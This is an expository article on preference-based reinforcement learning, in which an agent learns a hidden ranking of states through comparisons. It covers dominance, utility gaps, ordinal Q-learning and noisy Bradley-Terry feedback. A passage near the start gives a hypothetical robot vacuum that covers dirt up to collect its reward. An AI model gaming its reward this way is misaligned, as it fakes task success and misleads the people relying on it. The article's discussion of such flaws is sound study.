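# Learning a Hidden Preference Order over States in Reinforcement Learning: Exploration and Sample Complexity

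## What does it mean for an agent's reward to be a hidden order?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Usually, the environment returns a number called the reward after each action, and the agent looks for the behaviour that collects the largest total reward. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent receives no such number. It learns which states of the environment are better only by asking a judge, usually a human, to choose between two things the agent has experienced. In the simplest version, the judge answers according to a single fixed ranking of all the states from best to worst. This ranking is called the hidden order because the agent cannot see it.

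### The Markov decision process

The standard model for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and, for all states s and s′ and each action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking a in s leads to s′. These transition probabilities are the environment's dynamics. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

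A run, or episode, begins in a start state s₀ and lasts for H actions, where H is the horizon. It produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_H of states and actions. The agent follows a policy π, which gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s.

Conventional reinforcement learning adds a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action. The value of a policy, V(π), is the total reward it collects in an episode, averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy. An optimal policy has the highest possible value, V*. The reward function determines which of two outcomes is better and provides numbers to add up along a trajectory and average over chance, whereas a ranking only determines which outcome is better.

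### Why drop the numbers

Sometimes a task supplies natural numerical rewards. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) mentions the waiting times of lift passengers and the distance a robot covers while it learns to walk. More often, a designer has to make the numbers up. In a medical treatment study that the paper discusses, the designers scored the patient's death at −60, although nothing about death makes −60 more correct than −600. Similarly, a corner in football is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but hardly anyone could say by how much.

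Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trace the trouble with hand-made rewards to four sources:

- The agent may collect the reward without doing the task. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward when the camera shows no dirt can cover the dirt up.
- The reward often has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define it, and the two purposes pull apart.
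- An event to avoid at any cost calls for an infinitely negative reward, which breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer picks some arbitrary finite number.
- Several aims have to go into one number at an exchange rate that nobody knows.

Comparisons spare the designer from choosing numbers, but they do not address all four complaints equally well. A judge who sees only the camera image will also prefer the room with the covered-up dirt, and exchange rates are needed again as soon as the agent has to choose between gambles.

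### Where the formulation comes from

Planning with an order in place of a sum is an old idea in operations research. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) cites *Ordinal dynamic programming*, a work from the 1970s. In reinforcement learning, the formal framework dates from a 2012 paper by Fürnkranz and colleagues, who had published a preliminary version in 2011. They started from the observation that numerical rewards put all trajectories in a total order, whereas qualitative feedback may give only a partial one. For example, a doctor may decline to rank two courses of therapy if each does better on a different aim. Akrour and colleagues had proposed a related method in 2011 that learned to rank whole policies, while the 2012 framework was built to rank the actions available in a state.

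Comparing policies was the hard part from the start, because one policy can produce many different trajectories. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a popular rule of the period, which ranks one policy above another if a judge comparing a trajectory from each is more likely to prefer the first policy's. This rule can produce cycles, in which one policy beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Busa-Fekete and colleagues fixed this in 2014 with criteria from social choice theory, the study of voting rules.

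By 2017 the field had many algorithms, but Wirth and colleagues complained that few papers stated their assumptions. Their survey put the work under one definition, the Markov decision process with preferences, which keeps the usual states, actions and dynamics but replaces the reward with a set of comparisons between trajectories. Some of these comparisons may be wrong because the expert can err. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) keeps this model and describes the judge as an oracle that answers the agent's queries. Guarantees came later. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu and colleagues (2020) presented what they called the first finite-time analysis for the general problem, with bounds that hold after a definite number of steps and not just in the limit.

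### The hidden order, exactly

Let the environment have n states, and write s ≻ s′ when s is better than s′. The hidden order is a strict total order on the states, which means that for any two different states exactly one of s ≻ s′ and s′ ≻ s holds, and that if s ≻ s′ and s′ ≻ s″, then s ≻ s″. The order does not change as the agent learns.

This is a stronger assumption than many papers make. The 2012 framework allows some trajectories to be incomparable. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) allows preferences to form cycles. Its model gives every two state-action pairs a number for how strongly the user favours one over the other, and these numbers need not fit any ranking.

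At each step the agent sees which state it is in, which actions it can take, and which state follows. It can also ask which of two states it has visited ranks higher. It never sees a state's place in the ranking or how far apart two states are. The answers may be reliable or noisy. Models of noisy answers usually include a link function, which converts the difference in utility between two states into the probability that one is preferred to the other.

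Wirth and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "better state". In the long-term sense, a judge who prefers s to s′ has already taken into account everything that can follow from each, so the agent need only steer towards the best-ranked successor. In the short-term sense, the judge ranks the states themselves, and it is unclear whether one visit to the best state outweighs several visits to a merely good one. The hidden order has the short-term meaning, so the agent needs the dynamics to work out what each state leads to.

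No published paper seems to pose exactly this problem. The closest is *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026), in which a labeller compares two trajectories by the total of an unknown reward, and the agent must recover a reward function that agrees with the labeller on every possible pair of trajectories. For a labeller who never errs, their analysis uses the fact that the agent must at least find the total order of all state-action pairs at each step of the episode. If we rank states instead of pairs, and use the same ranking at every step, this order is the hidden order. An important difference is that Drago and colleagues assume the agent can construct any trajectory it wants to ask about, which they name as a limitation, whereas an agent with a hidden order must reach a state before it can ask about it.

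According to Colaço Carr and colleagues, Gilbert and colleagues (2015 and 2016) and Shani and colleagues (2024) also rank states, but only those in which an episode ends.

### Three kinds of feedback

Comparisons of two visited states fit the hidden order most directly. Each answer gives one fact about the ranking, and two such facts can imply a third by transitivity.

A judge can also compare two whole trajectories. This is the most widely used form, and Wirth and colleagues think it the least demanding for the expert, who can look at how a run turned out without judging its parts. But the agent then has to work out which states or actions made the preferred run better, which is known as the temporal credit assignment problem. Wirth and colleagues also knew of no algorithm that could handle two trajectories with different starting states, because the preference might then reflect the start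 and not the behaviour. However, a trajectory comparison can contain information that is missing from every comparison of states. If the judge adds up utilities and prefers a run through the best and the worst state to a run that visits a middling state twice, then the gap in utility between the best and middling states is larger than the gap between the middling and worst states.

The third kind is a grade on an ordered scale. Chess annotators use one, and Fürnkranz and colleagues list its seven symbols for a position, from a decisive advantage for White through equality to a decisive advantage for Black. Everyone agrees on the order of the symbols, but nobody has fixed what share of games White wins from a position with a given symbol. Weng's *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* builds a decision model on such grades. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the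 idea, which it calls reward tiers, to neural networks to avoid the bias of hand-tuned numbers. In Weng's model the agent knows the order of the grades from the beginning, whereas finding a hidden order is a large part of the agent's task.

Grades can be converted into comparisons by preferring the state with the higher grade, but Wirth and colleagues point out that pairwise comparisons alone are not enough to work out grades. If the scale has fewer grades than the environment has states, some states must tie. Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier combine the two kinds of feedback. Their agent receives ordinal rewards from the environment and can ask a tutor to compare sequences of those rewards, and their method tolerates some contradictions in the tutor's answers.

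### An example, and two budgets

A small example shows most of the difficulties. It has three outcomes, with the hidden order A ≻ B ≻ C. The agent takes one action from the start state, so H = 1. The safe action always leads to B, and the risky action leads to A or C with probability 1/2 each.

An agent new to this environment knows neither the dynamics, meaning where the actions lead and how often, nor the order. It can learn the dynamics only by acting in the environment, and the order only by asking the judge for comparisons. If it takes the risky action a hundred times, it can estimate the chance of reaching A to within about 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence. Three comparisons always settle the order of the three outcomes, and two are enough if the agent happens to ask about A and B and then about B and C.

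Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use the usual terms "sample complexity" for the number of interactions with the environment and "query complexity" for the number of times the learner calls on the human evaluators. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) explicitly aims to keep both small. Query complexity matters more in a fast simulator, where steps take almost no time and human attention is the main constraint, while sample complexity matters more on a physical robot, where each step takes time and causes wear.

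The budgets are separate but not independent. Wang and colleagues require the algorithm to ask the judge only about trajectories it has generated, since people may struggle to judge unfamiliar, artificial ones. The agent in the example therefore cannot ask about C until it has reached C. If it takes the safe action once and then the risky action until it has seen both A and C, it needs four episodes on average, one safe and three risky. In larger environments, reaching the states to ask about can take most of the effort. *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (2026) describes the same restriction for ordinary rewards, where an agent trying to explore a particular state may have to play many episodes before it happens to follow the right path.

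### Suboptimality and regret

Measures of how well an agent has learned compare its policy with the best one. The usual measures require more than an order. They require a utility u, which assigns each state a number so that u(s) > u(s′) exactly when s ≻ s′. The value V(π) of a policy π is the average of u(s₁) + … + u(s_H) over the episodes it produces, and its suboptimality is V* − V(π), where V* is the value of the best policy. A policy is ε-optimal if its suboptimality is at most ε. Because a learner may by chance see unrepresentative episodes, a typical guarantee is that it finds an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ chosen in advance.

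If u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.8 and u(C) = 0, the safe action has value 0.8 and the risky one 0.5, so always taking the risky action is suboptimal by 0.3. Multiplying every utility by ten would change this gap to 3, so its size is meaningful only on a fixed scale. Wang and colleagues fix the scale by restricting the reward for each step to between 0 and 1.

Suboptimality measures only the policy that the agent ends up with, while regret also includes what the agent loses on the way. If it follows policy π₁ in the first episode, π₂ in the second and so on, its regret after K episodes is the sum of V* − V(π₁), V* − V(π₂), …, V* − V(π_K). With the utilities above, each risky episode adds 0.3, even one that happens to end in A, because the definition compares averages. The exploration described earlier has three risky episodes on average, so it adds 0.9 to the regret on average. In pure exploration,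 where the guarantee covers only the final policy, this loss is not counted.

Regret does not count the comparisons an agent requests, so an agent can have low regret and still ask its judge for too many. Wu and Sun therefore treat regret and the number of queries as separate targets. Their algorithm has near-optimal worst-case regret and reduces the number of queries through active learning, in which the learner chooses which questions to ask.

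An agent with a hidden order cannot compute either quantity, because both contain differences such as u(B) − u(C), and the agent has learned only that this difference is positive. The choice of u also affects which action is optimal. Changing u(B) from 0.8 to 0.3 preserves the order of the outcomes but makes the risky action optimal.

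## When does an order over states settle which policy is best?

In the example above, changing u(B) reversed the best action without changing the order. This cannot happen if only the last state of an episode matters and the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. A policy that does not randomise then leads to one known final state. The agent can pick the highest-ranked final state it can reach and follow a route to it. Every utility that fits the hidden order gives this state the largest value among the reachable final states, so the route is optimal under all of them. Randomising does not help, because it can only mix in lower-ranked states.

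The order also suffices when outcomes are random but an episode can end in only two ways, A or B. If A ≻ B and a policy reaches A with probability p, its value is p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B). This value rises with p however small the difference between u(A) and u(B), so the agent should maximise p. The argument fails with three possible outcomes.

### Chance and sums

In the earlier example, the safe action leads to B and the risky one is an even gamble between A and C. If the utilities of A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, the safe action has the higher expected utility, 0.9 against 0.5, but if B's utility is only 0.1, the risky action is better, 0.5 against 0.1. Both sets of utilities rank A above B and B above C, so a judge with either set would give the same answers when asked which of two states is better. The agent could therefore ask for any number of these comparisons and still not know which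 action to take.

The best policy can also depend on how bad the worst trajectory is, which the order doesn't specify. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, consider three trajectories and two policies. The first policy produces the best or the middle trajectory with equal probability. The second produces the best with probability 0.8 and the worst with probability 0.2. With utilities of 4, 2 and 0, the second policy has the higher expected utility, 3.2 compared with 3. Lowering the worst utility from 0 to −2 doesn't change the order, but it reduces the second policy's expected utility to 2.8, which makes the first policy better.

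Adding up utilities over time causes the same difficulty even when nothing is random. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the agent can either visit A and then C, or visit B twice. If the utilities of A, B and C are (1, 0.9, 0), the totals are 1 and 1.8. If they are (1, 0.1, 0), the totals are 1 and 0.2. In both cases, which option is better depends on whether u(A) + u(C) is larger than 2u(B), and the order does not determine this. Episodes of different lengths would add to the difficulty, since adding the same positive constant to every utility would favour longer episodes without changing the order of the states.

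### First-order stochastic dominance

Some policies are nevertheless better than others under every utility that fits the order. To find the exact condition, number the states from best to worst as s₁, …, sₙ, and let N_k(π) be the average number of visits that policy π makes to the k best states in an episode. If only the final state matters, N_k(π) is the probability of ending in one of the k best states. Since all episodes have the same length, rearranging the sum of utilities gives

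V(π) − V(π′) = Σ [N_k(π) − N_k(π′)] · [u(s_k) − u(s_{k+1})],

where k runs from 1 to n − 1.

The utility gaps on the right are all positive, so if N_k(π) is at least as large as N_k(π′) for every k, and larger for some k, then π has the higher value whatever the gaps are. Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. If N_k(π) is smaller for even one k, then π′ has the higher value under any utility whose gap between s_k and s_{k+1} is large enough relative to the others. *Stochastic dominance in an ordinal world* (1996) develops dominance rules for data that have only an order, whereas the earlier rules it describes applied to quantities such as income and rates of return.

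In the example, the safe action ends in the best state with probability 0 and in one of the two best states with probability 1. For the risky action, both probabilities are 1/2. Neither action dominates, because the risky action has the higher first probability and the safe action has the higher second. If the risky action led to A or B instead of A or C, it would dominate.

Drago and colleagues prove the same condition for an order over whole trajectories. A dominating policy must be at least as likely as its rival to produce the best trajectory and no more likely to produce the worst, but these two requirements are not enough. One of their examples has four trajectories, listed from best to worst. One policy produces them with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2) and the other with probabilities (0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1). The first policy is more likely to produce the best trajectory, or one of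 the best two, but it is also twice as likely to produce the worst. Its expected utility is 0.2 higher than the second policy's under the utilities (4, 3, 2, 1) and 0.4 lower under (10, 9, 8, 1). Neither policy dominates the other, so a complete order over trajectories gives only a partial order over policies.

Checking dominance takes one pass through the list of trajectories, but that list can grow exponentially with the horizon. If the utility is a sum over states, the check needs only the n − 1 counts N_k. If some trajectories are incomparable, dominance must hold for every way of completing the order. For m trajectories there can be up to m! such completions, and Drago and colleagues conjecture that the problem has no efficient solution.

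The formula also shows that the order settles the choice exactly when one policy maximises every N_k. Maximising a single N_k is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with a reward of 1 in the k best states and 0 elsewhere. In the example, the risky action maximises N₁ and the safe one maximises N₂, so no policy is best for every utility. Drago and colleagues use a weaker definition, under which a policy is optimal if no other policy strictly dominates it. This definition can make every policy optimal, as in the example, where the safe action, the risky action and every random mixture of the two qualify.

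### Preferences over lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem of the 1940s shows what the agent would need in order to recover the gaps. The theorem starts from preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and not from preferences over the outcomes alone. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* restates it for trajectories. The preferences must rank any two lotteries and be transitive, and they must have two further properties:

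- Convexity: mixing two lotteries with a third one, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two is better.
- Interpolation: if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.

Preferences with all these properties rank lotteries by their average utility. The utility is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, so the preferences determine the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes.

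An agent can learn u(B) by asking the judge to choose between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. With the scale set so that u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the lottery has value p, so u(B) is larger than p if the judge prefers B and smaller if the judge prefers the lottery. By halving the remaining interval each time, the agent can find u(B) to within 0.001 in ten questions. Comparisons between states alone can't narrow the interval between 0 and 1, because any increasing transformation of a utility fits the same answers.

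The agent may not need the exact number. It needs only the answer for p = 1/2 to choose between the safe and risky actions, and the trajectory comparison described earlier gives the same information.

### Rules that use only the order

If the judge will not compare lotteries, the agent can pursue a goal that does not depend on the utility gaps between states. Besides guarding against the worst utility function that fits the order, the main options are to maximize a quantile of the outcome or the chance of beating a reference outcome.

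A quantile is the outcome at a chosen position in a policy's outcome distribution, ordered from worst to best. The median is the quantile at position 0.5. The safe action has B at every position, while the risky one has C below 0.5 and A above. An agent that maximises the 0.3-quantile therefore chooses the safe action, and one that maximises the 0.7-quantile chooses the risky one. The agent's designer has to choose the position, which determines the agent's attitude to risk.

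*Ordinal utility models of decision making under uncertainty* (1988) studies two rules, maximising a quantile and maximising the probability of an outcome above a fixed critical level. For a hidden order, the second amounts to maximising one of the N_k. Changing the utility without changing the order does not affect the choices under either rule, and both rules respect a weak form of stochastic dominance. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that computes an optimal policy for a quantile over a finite or infinite horizon, and test it on random decision processes and on the control of a data centre. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and Weng, 2016) applies the quantile criterion to reinforcement learning.

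However, a quantile ignores the rest of the distribution. An agent that maximises the 0.4-quantile is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability 0.61 and C with probability 0.39, even if C is a catastrophe.

Weng proposed using a reference point in 2011. The agent scores a policy by the chance that its outcome beats an outcome drawn from a reference distribution. *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* describes the quantile rule as the dual of this approach. The calculations below count a tie as half a win.

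Suppose the reference gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The safe action's outcome, B, beats C and ties with itself, so its score is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The risky action scores 0.9 when it leads to A and 0.3 when it leads to C, or 0.6 on average, so the safe action is better. If the reference probabilities are instead 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the safe action scores 0.3 and the risky action scores 0.4, so the risky action is better.

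| Reference weights on A, B, C | Score of A | Score of B (safe action) | Score of C | Risky action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The score of a policy is the average of the scores of its outcomes, so these scores behave like utilities. The gap between two neighbouring states equals half their combined weight in the reference. If all the weights are equal, so are the gaps, which is the same as using the ranks as utilities. The rule therefore still needs cardinal information, but takes it from the reference, so the agent's designer has to justify the reference instead of the rewards. This may be easier if there is a natural standard to beat, such as the results of an existing treatment. Conversely, Weng also uses the reference-point model to reinterpret the rewards in standard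 Markov decision processes.

### Ordinal Q-learning

Ordinal Q-learning builds a rule of this kind into standard Q-learning. For each state and action, standard Q-learning estimates the total future reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. After every step, it moves this estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state, where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

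*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, by Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, replaces the number with a list D(s, a) that has one entry for each reward tier. When action a in state s yields a reward of tier i and leads to s′, the update is

D(s, a) ← D(s, a) + α[e_i + γD(s′, a′) − D(s, a)].

Here α is the learning rate, e_i is a list with 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere, and a′ is the action that currently looks best in s′. The list for each action records how often each tier follows from it, with later rewards discounted. The algorithm then divides this list by its sum to get a probability distribution. An action's score is the chance that a tier drawn from its distribution beats a tier drawn from another available action's distribution, averaged over the other actions, with a tie counted as half a win.

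In the example of the safe and risky actions, each beats the other half the time, so both score 0.5. If the probability of A rose to 0.51, the agent would always take the risky action, no matter how bad C was. Each action is scored against the alternatives, so removing one can also change how the others rank. Dividing by the sum also discards the length of a run, so a long run and a short run with the same proportions of tiers get the same score.

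The 2019 experiments used two small control tasks. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in Acrobot it swings up a jointed arm. Zap and colleagues converted the tasks' numerical rewards into ranks and compared ordinal Q-learning with conventional Q-learning. They also ran conventional Q-learning on rewards rescaled by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by 100.

On CartPole, the ordinal version did better than the conventional one after 400 episodes and reached the maximum score of 200 sooner. On Acrobot, it started more slowly, but after 10,000 episodes both won about 30 per cent of the time. With neural networks, the ordinal version and the conventional one with the original rewards won Acrobot almost every time after 1,000 episodes, while the conventional one with altered rewards won about 60 per cent of the time. The table-based ordinal version took about twice as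 long to compute as the conventional one on CartPole and one and a half times as long on Acrobot.

These results show that a learner can learn from ranks alone on tasks of this size. The comparison with altered rewards tests only how sensitive conventional learning is to the scale and zero point of the rewards, because subtracting a constant and dividing by 100 keeps all the gaps in proportion. It does not test a change like the one from (1, 0.9, 0) to (1, 0.1, 0). Zap and colleagues also assumed deterministic transitions, which removes the gambles in which the gaps matter most.

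### When no policy is best

Comparing policies by the chance that one beats the other can go wrong even if the judge never makes a mistake. Xu and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons of trajectories can produce a cycle of policies and so leave no unique optimal policy. A small calculation shows how. Let there be five final states, numbered from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and three policies:

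- P leads to state 1 with probability 0.3 and to state 4 with probability 0.7.
- Q always leads to state 3.
- R leads to state 2 with probability 0.6 and to state 5 with probability 0.4.

Q beats P with probability 0.7, and R beats Q with probability 0.6. But P beats R with probability 0.58, because P wins if it reaches state 1, or if it reaches state 4 and R reaches state 5.

The winner of such a contest can also be a much worse policy than the loser. Xu and colleagues describe one policy that earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and another that always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average but wins only one comparison in ten. To rule out such cases, they assume that if one policy has a higher value than another, its chance of winning exceeds 1/2 by at least a constant multiple of the difference in value. This holds if the transitions are deterministic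 and the better trajectory always wins with the same probability above 1/2, or if a trajectory's probability of winning rises linearly with its advantage in reward. In the second case, the noise in the judge's answers provides information about the size of the reward gaps that perfect answers would not.

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* introduces the Direct Preference Process, which starts from a preference relation over all probability distributions of trajectories. Both the next observation and the agent's actions may depend on the entire history. To guarantee that some policy is best from every point an episode can reach, the relation must be complete and transitive, and it must also satisfy consistency, a weaker form of convexity. Under consistency, mixing two distributions with the same third one may turn a strict preference between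 them into a tie but must not reverse it. When the relation meets these conditions, a deterministic optimal policy exists.

Without consistency, the best policy can change partway through, as it can under the median rule. Suppose the agent goes straight to A with probability 0.2 and otherwise must choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6. At the moment of choice, the gamble's median is C, so B is better. But from the start, a plan to gamble reaches A with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, so its median is A, while a plan to take B has median B. An agent that maximises the median would therefore plan to gamble but take B when the choice arose. No policy, even a randomised one, is best at both moments.

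Consistency is also weak enough to allow goals that no numerical reward can express. In one example from the same paper, an event such as a patient's death is unacceptable. Any plan that risks the event ranks below every plan that avoids it, and risky plans rank by the probability of the event alone. Another example uses a second criterion only to break ties in the first. Optimal policies exist in both cases, although interpolation fails. In the medical case, the designer no longer needs an infinite penalty or an arbitrary −60. But a hidden order over states does not provide these preferences over lotteries, so the judge or the designer must still supply them.

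In Mitten's model, a decision maker has a preference order over outcomes. *Ordinal Dynamic Programming*, the 1970s work mentioned earlier, extends this model to infinite horizons. It shows that if any policy is optimal, then some stationary policy, which acts by the same rule at every step, is optimal too.

### From preferences to rewards

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines whether such a reward can always express what a designer wants. It considers three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a partial order over policies, and a partial order over trajectories. It proves that each kind includes goals that no Markov reward can express.

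One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. A reward that makes both policies optimal makes either action optimal in either state, so using the same action in both states is also optimal. In another example, the agent should always move in the same direction on a grid, but it can choose any direction.

It is not rare for a set of acceptable policies to have no reward that expresses it. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no such reward. They also give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. But a goal that rewards can express in two environments may need a different reward in each.

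When a judge ranks whole runs or policies, the ranking may depend on combinations of states that no sum of per-state rewards can capture. A hidden order over states does not have this problem, because any utility that fits it is already a Markov reward.

Drago and colleagues connect preferences, utilities and rewards in one framework, without assuming that the judge has a hidden reward in mind. If the judge can rank all trajectories, a single utility, which assigns each trajectory a number, can represent the ranking, and infinitely many utilities would do so. If some trajectories are incomparable, the agent needs several utilities, and one trajectory is better than another only if it scores at least as high on every utility and higher on at least one. Finding the smallest sufficient number of utilities is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They therefore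 offer a faster method that may use more utilities than necessary.

The method's last step looks for a Markov reward whose totals come as close as possible to a utility that fits the ranking. For a complete ranking, it sets the best trajectory's utility to 1 and the worst one's to 0, requires a minimum gap between neighbours in the ranking, and chooses the remaining utilities and the rewards together to minimise the squared error. If the error is η, replacing the utility with the reward lowers performance by at most 2√η. The guarantee measures performance by the method's chosen utility, which was selected because a reward could fit it well. The judge's own utility may have quite different gaps, so the resulting policy can be wrong for the judge even when η = 0.

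## What do noisy or contradictory comparisons tell the agent?

A judge who never errs gives the same answers about A, B and C whether B is almost as good as A or barely better than C. A judge who sometimes errs can be more informative. If mistakes are more common when two states are close in utility, the rate of mistakes measures how close they are.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual model of such a judge is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item i a positive strength pᵢ, and the judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it is common to write the strength as the exponential of a score. If the score is the utility u, the formula becomes

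P(i ≻ j) = σ(u(i) − u(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The curve σ is the logistic function, the most widely used link function. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes link functions in general as increasing functions F with F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so the two items' chances of winning add up to 1.

The agent can invert the formula to calculate the difference in utility from how often the judge prefers i. If the judge prefers i with probability p, the difference is ln(p / (1 − p)), known as the log-odds. The difference is about 1 if the judge chooses the better state 73 times in 100, about 2 if 88 times, and about 3 if 95 times.

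How often the judge prefers one state to another distinguishes the two cases that error-free answers could not. With utilities (1, 0.9, 0) for A, B and C, the judge prefers A to B 52 per cent of the time and B to C 71 per cent of the time, and the agent should take the safe action, which leads to B. With utilities (1, 0.1, 0), the percentages are reversed, and the agent should take the even gamble between A and C.

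Now suppose the judge gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whatever the two states are. The better state then wins 90 per cent of the time in every pair, under both sets of utilities. If the agent repeats each question often enough, the majority answers still give the order, but the agent can't tell from the frequencies how much better one state is than another.

Even under the Bradley-Terry model, a careful judge who sees small differences in utility gives the same frequencies as a careless judge who sees large ones. To allow for this, many papers multiply the difference by a constant β, which is larger for a more careful judge. If the agent doesn't know β, it can learn only the ratios between the differences. These ratios are enough to choose a policy, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

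### What trajectory comparisons determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) examine how much of a reward function an agent could recover from unlimited data. Their reward depends on the state, action and next state, and γ is again the discount factor. The judge compares trajectories by total discounted reward, either without error or with Bradley-Terry noise, which the paper calls Boltzmann noise. The paper treats complete trajectories separately from fragments, which can begin in any state and have any length.

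| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping |
| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | Potential shaping and scale |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments much more |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | At least potential shaping and scale |

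In every row, the data also don't determine the rewards of transitions that can't occur. For complete trajectories, the same is true of transitions the agent can't reach from the start.

The first result follows from comparing a single transition with a fragment that has no actions, and so has a total reward of zero. The log-odds that the judge prefers the transition, divided by β, equal the reward for that transition. The judge must be able to say whether taking one step is better than taking none, which may be difficult for a person.

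Potential shaping moves reward between steps by assigning a number Φ(s) to each state and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, so the discounted total changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the start state. If Φ is the same for every start state, the totals of all complete trajectories change by the same amount. The agent can't detect this change by comparing them, but the change doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

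The second and third rows of the table differ only in the scale. Noisy comparisons therefore provide the same information about the relative sizes of gaps as the choices between lotteries in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, although the randomness is in the judge's answers rather than in the options.

Skalse and colleagues prove that what an agent can learn about the rewards from error-free comparisons of fragments depends on the environment. In one example, a single state has two actions, with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the second action once is worth exactly as much as taking the first twice. The judge's indifference between these fixes the ratio of the rewards, so only their scale remains unknown. In another example, the agent receives a positive reward for its first move and then stays forever in a state with zero reward. The judge's answers show only that the first reward is positive.

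Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons are enough to find an optimal policy in a fixed environment, while error-free comparisons in general are not. They warn that this result depends heavily on the form of the noise and on unlimited data. The agent must know the exact probability of each answer, and many other kinds of noise don't provide the same cardinal information.

### Error-free comparisons of sums

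The example with rewards 1 and 1 + γ shows that even a judge who makes no mistakes can reveal the sizes of rewards, if the question compares sums. Suppose u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, and ignore discounting. If the judge prefers visiting A and then C to visiting B twice, then 1 > 2u(B), so u(B) is below 1/2. The opposite answer puts u(B) above 1/2.

Longer runs give tighter bounds on u(B). Suppose two runs each have m visits. The first visits A j times and C the rest of the time, and the second visits only B. The judge's preference shows whether u(B) is above or below j/m. With runs of ten visits, four well-chosen questions narrow u(B) to an interval of width 0.1. Runs of m visits can only test multiples of 1/m, whereas a lottery can use any probability. The agent must also be able to produce these runs, and the judge must add up utilities instead of, for example, remembering only the worst moment.

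### Ordered grades and an unreliable tutor

*Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor*, by Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, combines summed rewards with noisy feedback. The agent receives a grade after each action and knows the order of the grades, e₁ < e₂ < … < eₖ, but not their numerical values. It summarises a run by counting how often each grade occurs, discounting grades received later in the run. With these counts written as β₁, …, βₖ, the run is worth β₁e₁ + … + βₖeₖ.

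If the tutor never errs, each answer gives a linear inequality for the unknown values. The agent sets e₁ = 0 and eₖ = 1 and keeps track of all the values that satisfy the inequalities. To compare two new runs, it calculates the smallest and largest possible difference in their worth. If both have the same sign, the earlier answers already determine which run is better, so the agent doesn't ask. For example, suppose there are three grades and the agent has learned that the middle one is worth less than 1/2. Three middle grades are then worth less than 1.5, so two top grades and one bottom grade, which are worth 2, are better.

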